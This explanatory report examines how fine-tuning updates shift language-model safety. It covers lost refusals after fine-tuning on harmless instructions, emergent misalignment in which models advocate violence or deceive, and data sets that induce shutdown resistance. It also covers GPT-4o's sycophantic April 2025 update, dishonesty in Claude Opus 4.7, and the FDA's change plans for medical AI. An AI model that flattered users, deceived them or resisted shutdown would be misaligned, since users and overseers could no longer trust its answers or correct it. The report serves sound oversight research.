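Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They trained on public data sets of ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind a company might use to make a model more helpful. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score after one pass through the data.

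| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The losses were consistently larger for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the rest, so an average over all 11 categories understates the losses in those four.

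Alpaca contains tens of thousands of examples, but Qi and colleagues did far more damage by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 deliberately harmful ones, which raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. The amount of training did not reliably predict the result either. Higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) and smaller batches generally increased the damage, but more passes through Alpaca did not necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues suspect this is because too much repetition also made the model worse at answering harmful requests.

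Size is also a poor guide to the effect of harmless data, which a developer is more likely to class as a minor change than deliberately harmful data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an experiment on two versions of a Llama 3 model with added safety training. Both resisted every attack in the test until they were fine-tuned on only 100 examples from Alpaca, after which the attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time on one and 85.7% on the other. The models and tests differ from those of Qi and colleagues, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they would make it hard to defend a rule such as "fewer than 1,000 examples is a minor change". Two other skills the models had learned declined much less, so a developer who checked only ordinary performance would have seen little wrong.

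Data filters don't solve this problem, because harmless examples contain nothing for them to catch, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 such examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

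*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same pattern after training two seven-billion-parameter models on mathematics, sentiment classification and code rather than general instructions. It treats the loss as forgetting, in which training on a new task erodes what the model learned earlier.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Developers know to test for lost refusals, but narrow training can also produce behaviour with no obvious connection to the data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues came across it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

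Most later studies kept the original style of test, in which another language model scores answers to a small set of open-ended questions, sometimes fewer than ten. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test. They fine-tuned eight models with public weights on each of 13 data sets chosen to cause the effect, using the same training settings throughout. They compared each fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning on up to 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 data sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers.

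If $r$ is the share of answers that show a behaviour before training and $r'$ the share afterwards, their measure of the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer now shows the behaviour. For example, a rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 data sets.

| Model (the last number is billions of parameters) | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
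|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Every model was fine-tuned on the same 13 data sets with the same settings, yet the average shift varied from almost nothing to more than half of the possible range. The shift had no clear relation to the number of parameters. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since a less capable model also gives more wrong answers. Qwen3.8's result may be partly due to its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method left some of its components unchanged, and another method might affect it more.

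The choice of test mattered as well. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18 on the larger test. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

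Each combination was trained only once, so the random seed could explain some of the differences between models. But other fine-tuning experiments found seed effects of a few points, and effects of that size would not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The scores come from two language models, and only one person checked their judgements.

Another replication, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning but found it very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code without changing the content, and turned insecure code into advice. Such changes of format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more readily to other subjects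 than to other tasks. A model that learned to be a bad tutor was a bad tutor across subjects, but was less affected on other tasks.

The brittleness is reassuring because many narrow updates won't have this effect, but it also makes it hard to classify an update from a description of its data. A change notice might record the subject, source and number of examples but leave out the feature that mattered, much as a prepreg supplier might record an ingredient's chemistry but overlook the shape of its particles.

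### Traits passed through unrelated data

A careful reader of Betley and colleagues' data could at least have seen that the code was insecure. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses the teacher's.

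Nief and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 examples, usually in six versions generated with different random seeds, and varied how many numbers the training could adjust. They used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and adds a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and the rank $r$ determines how many numbers training adjusts. With a rank of 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers for a square matrix with 4,096 rows, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

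The trait grew stronger and then weaker as the rank rose, so side effects did not simply increase with the number of adjustable parameters. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The rank at which the effect peaked also varied by trait, from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles, so no single rank threshold would work even for this one model.

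The trait also depended on the system prompt. In one set of runs at rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the system prompt used in training and in 0.9% under another. An evaluation that used only the second prompt would have missed the trait.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. They found none in Llama 3.1. However, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. The LoRA explanation could therefore be incomplete for commercial models, even if it is right for open ones.

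*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small data sets, of about 150 examples each, that resemble ordinary training data but induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or showing distress. The researchers kept 6,575 data sets. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

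These data sets are all about the same size, so their size doesn't indicate which behaviour each will induce. Ye and colleagues found each one by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of them also raised the chosen behaviour in all five other models tested. The share was 53% among the data sets whose effects were hardest to predict.

Ye and colleagues went looking for such data, so their collection can't show how common it is. The induced behaviours were often infrequent, and some data sets did not reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again. A developer who repeated the fine-tuning for release, instead of releasing the weights already tested, could therefore get a different side effect from the one in the tests.

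### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change was to reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account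 OpenAI published just after the rollback, attributes the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's evaluations before release generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and included safety tests aimed mostly at direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to two versions, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

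Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The measures OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to please users in the moment will tend to do well on those ratings.

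OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even without precise measurements. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try updates early.

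OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected a "fairly subtle" change. This was equivalent to assigning the wrong level in the composites scheme. The case also suggests that it is unsafe to classify a release by looking at each change separately, because testing changes one at a time will miss any harm that arises only when they are combined.

OpenAI later traced a more trivial fault to a similar cause. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

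During training, however, the habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training data may have reinforced it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Soon after GPT-5.1 launched, a safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and OpenAI had counted how often answers mentioned them, but the result did not look especially alarming at the time.

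In a more serious case, cited by Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found that business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had increased dishonesty. The problem came to light after release, and the company left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, writes that the newer model was more honest but somewhat worse at resisting prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in material the model reads. He thinks the omission is the likely reason, since the omitted training had also covered resistance to prompt injection. An update that only removes harmful training can therefore have side effects too.

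### Updates that change little

Many updates do less damage than these cases suggest. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on harmless answers, using the same prompts and settings as for the harmful versions, and the controls' behaviour showed almost no change. This appears to conflict with the losses that Qi and colleagues measured after harmless training. The experiments used different models, learning rates and tests, and nobody has isolated the reason for the different results. Neither experiment establishes that harmless fine-tuning is generally safe or generally unsafe.

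The training method can also greatly affect how much an update changes a model's behaviour, even when the data is the same. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data raised the success rate of attacks above 96% on all five models tested. The rate stayed near its starting value with a method that holds the model closer to its original behaviour when the training looks risky.

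*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate examples. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers an explanation and, with it, a better measure of an update's size. It asks how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original. For one prompt, the distance between two models that give answer $y$ with probabilities $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ is the KL divergence

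$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

which is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability. *RL's Razor* averages this distance over prompts from the new task, and reports that it reliably predicts how much performance the model loses on old ones. The training method matters only through this distance. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the strength of the relationship as $R^2 = 0.96$, meaning that the distance accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

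This is the closest thing so far to the 2% rule for resin content. A developer can calculate it after training and before release, without testing every old skill. But it measures forgetting, and both the sycophancy and the goblins were new habits that the models learned through reinforcement learning. The distance is also an average, so it would barely change if an update completely changed the response to one prompt in 10,000, whatever that response was. Part of the evidence comes from a toy problem in which a model separates odd from even handwritten digits.

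Distance between the weights is less promising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay very close to the original in their parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* found no reliable warning signs of misalignment in the LoRA corrections or in the size of the training steps.

### Predicting an effect from the data

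People seem to be bad at predicting how an update will change a model's behaviour by reading the training data, which a developer might try if size is a poor guide. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read data sets from their collection and pick, from a list of eight, a behaviour that each would induce. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, which was this high because many data sets induced more than one behaviour. A recent OpenAI model scored 86%.

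That figure overstates the model's ability, because the model often chose "resisting shutdown", which happened to be a correct answer for 67% of the data sets. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour that each data set was built to induce, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both also chose from a list, whereas the developers of GPT-4o and Opus 4.7 had to think of the side effect themselves.

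Li and colleagues tried to predict misalignment from the original model's internal activity. They measured how far the model's activity on each of 822 test questions was from its average activity on the training data. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and scored its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, questions closer to that average tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning there was almost no relationship (−0.07). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

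The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method works on a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation from the layer of the model where it was strongest. More importantly, every data set they used was already known to cause misalignment. The method predicts where a bad data set will do the most harm, but they did not test whether it can tell a bad data set from a good one. It could still help a developer decide which questions to ask after an update.

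Another approach uses what Runjin Chen and colleagues call persona vectors. As Li and colleagues describe the method, a developer gives a model an "evil" system prompt and then a "kind" one, and records the difference in its internal activity as a vector. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along such vectors, so a developer could in principle check whether new training data pushes it towards a known bad trait.

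Li and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment is a change of persona in this sense. They also tested a related claim, that all misaligned models share one internal direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model that gave bad medical advice made that model worse. This suggests that a detector built from one kind of bad data may not work on another, though it doesn't refute persona vectors. Somebody also has to name the trait before any such detector can be built.

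### Finding a change after training

A developer who has trained the new version can compare its internal workings with the old one's, a practice called model diffing. This is useful mainly because nobody has to know in advance what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that model diffing could have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release, though no one has published a test of that.

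The methods work quite well on models that researchers have altered on purpose. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give to every possible next token. These scores can reveal what fine-tuning changed even on text unrelated to the new behaviour, and even when the written answers look the same. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares internal features, and claims to isolate the effects of fine-tuning without false positives. In its comparison with other methods, however, "false positive" means that a method found no feature shown to cause the behaviour, which most people would call a miss.

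*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives more detail on what such methods miss. It tested two methods, one of which uses internal features. Both detected that a misaligned model was giving harmful advice, but neither detected that researchers had trained another model to assume its user was female. They instead reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of that training. The methods also found undocumented differences between the preview and final versions of a Gemini model, so they can be useful on commercial releases, though people still have to judge which differences matter.

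It can also be hard to tell whether a feature in the new model came from the fine-tuning (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This is likely to be harder for a release like GPT-4o's, which combines several changes, than for a model trained on one narrow topic.

### Can any of this set a level?

If a data screen predicts dishonesty or a comparison of the two models turns up a new habit, the developer has good reason to raise the update's level and test more. A clean result is a much weaker reason to lower the level and test less. Three language models, given the eight possible behaviours, all failed to identify the intended one for 20% of the data sets that Ye and colleagues collected. Nobody has measured how often such screens miss a side effect in the large, mixed updates that companies release.

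A developer could still be confident that training on harmful answers is riskier than training on harmless answers to the same prompts, and that a method that keeps the model close to its original behaviour is safer than one that doesn't. But the risk also depends on the model, so a risk level assigned for one model may be wrong for its successor. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, an update that counted as minor for Qwen3.8-27B would have been a major change for Ministral-3-14B.

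The nearest AI equivalent of prepreg suppliers' long experience would be a record of past updates to one family of models, listing the data, the method, the predicted side effects and the side effects found later. Developers probably have much of this information already, but most of what they have published is a few accounts of updates that went wrong. Readers can't learn from these how many similar updates went well.

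## How do medical device regulators approve changes to AI in advance?

Some makers of medical AI can retrain a model and release the new version without asking the regulator again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the manufacturer submits with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what results count as a pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, provided it follows the plan.

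### The law and the guidance

A manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a model that learns from data, that could mean a new submission after every retraining. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes FDA's earlier practice of approving only locked algorithms, which don't change after approval, and reviewing every update separately.

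In an April 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed authorising some changes in advance. Congress provided the legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission. FDA said in a webinar that the section applies to all types of device, not only those that use AI.

FDA's detailed recommendations for AI are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in December 2024. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, FDA published a new version on 18 August 2025. On its page for the 2025 version, FDA asks for the same three parts as before. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart and example scenarios in the new version that help manufacturers decide when they still need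 a new submission. The 2024 version also had both.

The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. But if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, FDA will generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and can seize it or seek a court order.

Regulators elsewhere have considered similar schemes. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) reports that the British regulator, the MHRA, has proposed adopting such plans, and that Article 43 of the EU's AI Act exempts some changes to systems that keep learning after sale. Manufacturers in the EU must satisfy both the AI Act and the regulation on medical devices, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains.

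### What a plan contains

A plan opens with a description of the proposed modifications. FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples include retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adding a new input such as the patient's age. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether all users will get the same version, and whether a person or the software will make the change. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on them.

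The modification protocol is the longest part. It has four components:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the people and software doing the training. Test data should generally come from different sites.
- **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the model may change and what will prompt a retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
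- **Performance tests.** It sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria beforehand. The new version must meet the specifications for the change and any others that the change might affect. FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare it with both the original device and the latest version, which makes it harder for small losses to add up unnoticed.
- **Updates.** It describes how it will install the new version, tell users what has changed, revise the labelling and monitor the results.

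The plan ends with an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change. FDA also asks the manufacturer to assess how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had with GPT-4o, where each change had looked beneficial on its own. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before making the changes, so much of it has to be prediction.

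### Changes outside the plan, and failed tests

Section 515C does not allow a plan to change a device's intended use. FDA also thinks most changes to the indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions a device is for, would be too hard to assess in advance. It may accept some narrow ones, such as allowing use with an additional piece of equipment. The ordinary rules apply to any change the plan doesn't list. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

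Minor changes that don't require a submission also stay outside the plan, and the manufacturer only documents them. The overall arrangement resembles the levels of change for prepreg.

If a retrained model misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted image file. This rule is stricter than the retest rule in composites equivalency and closer to the one for prepreg batches, where a retest requires a reason.

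### Fibresolve

Fibresolve is a program that analyses CT scans of the lungs to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which is lung scarring with no known cause. Imvaria, a company in Berkeley, California, makes it. Its answer is either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". Its accuracy is described by its sensitivity, the share of patients with IPF that it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without IPF that it does not flag.

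FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the test of the original version on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The program had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 87%. A panel of five experts, who had to apply strict criteria, scored 13% and 96%. FDA objected to the study's design because Imvaria had compared sensitivity with the panel's but specificity with a fixed value of 80%, and both comparisons favoured the device. It still authorised Fibresolve for its "small probable benefit". Because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, it also required another study using modern scans.

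The clearance letter and summary from FDA (2025) show that Imvaria later added a plan, which FDA cleared on 7 November 2025. The plan permits three changes:

- a new model architecture
- new training data
- additional inputs, potentially age, sex and lung function tests, alongside the scan

Each changed version must match the previous one, show non-inferior performance, and meet the statistical standards of the original study. The public summary gives no numerical limits.

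In July 2026, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues described the first update, with some numbers, in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. Version 2 adds a second model that combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call this a single modification, although it combines two of the three changes in FDA's summary. They tested version 2 on the same 300 patients.

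| Measure | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity (95% interval) | No worse than −10 points | – | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity (95% interval) | No worse than −10 points | – | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met all four limits. The 30% limit is stricter in practice than the margin of 10 points, which looks generous because a version that lost that much sensitivity would miss about a quarter of the patients that version 1 detects. To show at the 5% level that its sensitivity exceeds 30%, a device has to detect at least 33 of the 83 patients with IPF. Version 1 detected 34, so version 2 could detect only one fewer and still meet this limit.

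The basis for the margin is weak. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues based it on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1. A smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and so allowed a wider margin. A better basis would be the harm that extra missed diagnoses or false alarms would do to patients.

The choice of scans is another weakness. Fibresolve's label requires CT slices no more than 3 mm thick, and only 137 of the 300 scans qualify. Version 2 had a specificity of 84.5% on those scans, but they included only 97 patients without IPF, too few to show that the true specificity is above 80% (one-sided binomial test, p ≈ 0.16). FDA had noted the same problem with version 1, and a plan that reuses the original study's standards also repeats that study's faults.

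### How common are these plans?

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 devices with change control plans, or 16.7% of the 168 AI devices that FDA cleared or approved in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December 2024, so later figures may be higher. These counts measure adoption and include plans whether or not their margins are well chosen.

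### Testing on the same patients again

Imvaria measured the change more precisely by running both versions on the same 300 patients. The versions gave the same answer for 290 of them, so the comparison depends on the other ten. The published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. If Imvaria had tested the versions on separate groups of the same size, the interval for the change in sensitivity would have been about three times as wide.

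But both versions could also have been run on new patients, which would have kept this advantage. Confirming which of them really had IPF would have been difficult, though. In the original group, 94.7% of patients had a diagnosis supported by surgical tissue, and half waited at least 213 days for a final diagnosis. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision, though they acknowledge that it is not an independent validation.

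The danger of reusing a test set grows with the number of versions tested on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 new versions, none better than the old one, and tests them all on these patients. The standard error of the change in sensitivity is about 2.6 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to have improved by about 5 points, which is more than the 3.6 that Imvaria reported. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe only one new version, so there's no reason to think this happened with Fibresolve. But a regulator who sees only the best result can't tell how many other versions the developer tested.

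Repeated attempts also weaken a non-inferiority test. If a developer runs the test at the 5% level on ten versions that are all worse by the full margin, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Even an honest developer who releases every version it tests will learn which test patients the model gets wrong, and may choose the next change with them in mind. Scores on those patients can then rise without any benefit to others. Imvaria kept test patients out of the training data, which prevents the model from memorising them but doesn't prevent the developer from choosing changes that suit them.

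This problem affects composites engineers less because each comparison uses up new test coupons, so nobody can tune a cure cycle to a particular set.

Feng and colleagues studied bio-creep, the decline in performance that repeated approvals can allow. They compared simple approval rules that offer no guarantee with rules that limit how often a bad update is approved. The stricter rules use alpha-investing, which gives the developer a limited allowance for error. Each test uses some of the allowance, and a success restores some. The stricter rules' guarantees apply when the patient population and the source of data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder case where the patient population changes over time. It criticises methods whose error limits are too wide to be useful, and methods guaranteed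 only to do nearly as well as the best available series of updates, which could itself be poor.

FDA's own answer is mostly to ask how the manufacturer will restrict access to test data, and how it will supplement or replace old data with newer data so that the results reflect current patients and care. The study of modern scans that FDA required for Fibresolve could supply newer data. Until Imvaria tests its updates on newer scans, a drop in performance that affects only images from modern scanners could go unnoticed.

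### Subgroups and disclosure

An update can improve the average result and still make a device worse for some patients. FDA therefore asks manufacturers to ensure that their data represent the people who will use the device, including by age, sex, race and severity of disease. Imvaria's protocol also requires the company to confirm that results for subgroups are no worse than before.

The data for Fibresolve are too limited to confirm this for most groups. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup results as exploratory and say the results don't support claims about any particular group. If the two versions disagree as often within a subgroup as they do overall, a subgroup test with a 10-point margin needs nearly 40 patients with IPF to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing, and the whole test set has 83. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions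 detected only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the update's new inputs neither helped nor harmed the patients who would gain most from an early diagnosis.

Outsiders often can't check such groups. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 43.5% of the public summaries for 2024 reported patients' sex and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. These figures cover all 168 devices, including those without plans.

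The plans are only partly public. An entry in the FDA device database shows whether a device has one. FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. Fibresolve's summary includes the requirement that version 2 be non-inferior but omits the 10-point margin. Published accounts also differ on when the plan began. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues place it in the original authorisation, while FDA's summary describes it as an addition in 2025.

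Supporters reply that failing to authorise changes in advance can also harm patients. The surgical society SAGES warns in its white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay beneficial improvements. That is a good argument for authorising changes in advance, but it doesn't justify keeping the pass limits secret, since publishing them would not slow down an update.

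### How close is this to composite equivalency?

Both schemes let a manufacturer avoid repeating the full program, and both set the pass limits before testing. The table compares them by analogy.

| | Composite equivalency | PCCP |
|---|---|---|
| When reviewers consider a change | When the supplier proposes it | Before the manufacturer makes it, often long before |
| Where the limits come from | Published formulas and the baseline data | The manufacturer proposes them and FDA reviews them |
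| What the test presumes | The material is unchanged | For Fibresolve, the new version is worse by at least the margin |
| What happens after a failure | One retest, then the old material or a new qualification | No release, and no retest unless the cause lies outside the plan |

Fibresolve's plan uses statistics better suited to the purpose than NCAMP's, because a small test set makes its tests harder to pass. NCAMP is more open about the limits of its procedure, and its reviewers can consider the actual change instead of a general description. "Model architecture modification" could cover anything from an extra layer to a completely different model. FDA relies on the performance tests to catch any resulting harm.

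That approach is reasonable for Fibresolve because the device has a narrow task. It answers one question about one kind of scan, and its only possible outputs are "suggestive of IPF" and "inconclusive", so an update cannot introduce behavior such as flattering users. Doctors eventually learn the right answer, and a specialist team considers the result alongside other evidence. Sensitivity and specificity therefore cover most of what could go wrong, as long as the test patients resemble the patients the device is used on.

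A device built on a general-purpose language model would be harder to fit into a plan. FDA's guidance covers AI-enabled devices broadly, so a manufacturer could propose moving to the model's next release as a planned change. But another company would decide what that release contained, and the manufacturer might not be able to describe the change or the new training data in the detail FDA asks for. The manufacturer could reduce the problem by staying on a fixed version until it had tested the next one, and by restricting the device to a few possible answers. If the device gave patients advice in free text, the manufacturer would also have to decide which of the model's many other behaviours to test.

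## What must developers of general-purpose models retest after an update?

At the end of 2026, no law in the EU, California or New York gives developers of general-purpose AI models a list of tests to repeat after an update. The EU comes closest. Under its code of practice, a developer must reassess a model before releasing a change that undermines the earlier case for its safety, but the developer is the first to judge whether a change does that. California and New York require large companies to publish their risk assessments of "substantially modified" models, but let the companies decide what counts as a substantial modification. The companies' own policies mostly call for new assessments when a model becomes more capable.

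### Updating a model report in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one voluntary way to comply. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties it covers.

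The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company that has signed the Code to carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. The company must consider at least four risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Listing those conditions ties the company's safety claim to stated circumstances, much as a process specification does for an allowable.

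After release, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies itself, such as a date, an amount of extra training or a wider group of users. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples are:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
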